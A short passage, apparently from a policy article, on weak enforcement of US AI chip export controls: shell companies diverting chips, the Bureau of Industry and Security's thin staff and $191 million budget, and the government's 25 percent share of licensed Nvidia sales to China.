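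Finding diverted chips is much more expensive. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Center for Strategic and International Studies study, which found that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, but the government can take years to expose it. The Center for a New American Security notes that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Nanos and colleagues expect at least $11 billion worth of AI servers to pass through Indonesia and Malaysia to China in 2026.

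BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025 for all its work, including AI chip controls. Nvidia took in that much every four hours in its latest quarter. The government's 25 percent share of one quarter's $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China would be $600 million, about three times BIS's annual budget. Doubling that budget would therefore cost much less than a year of payments at that rate. The revenue share also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.
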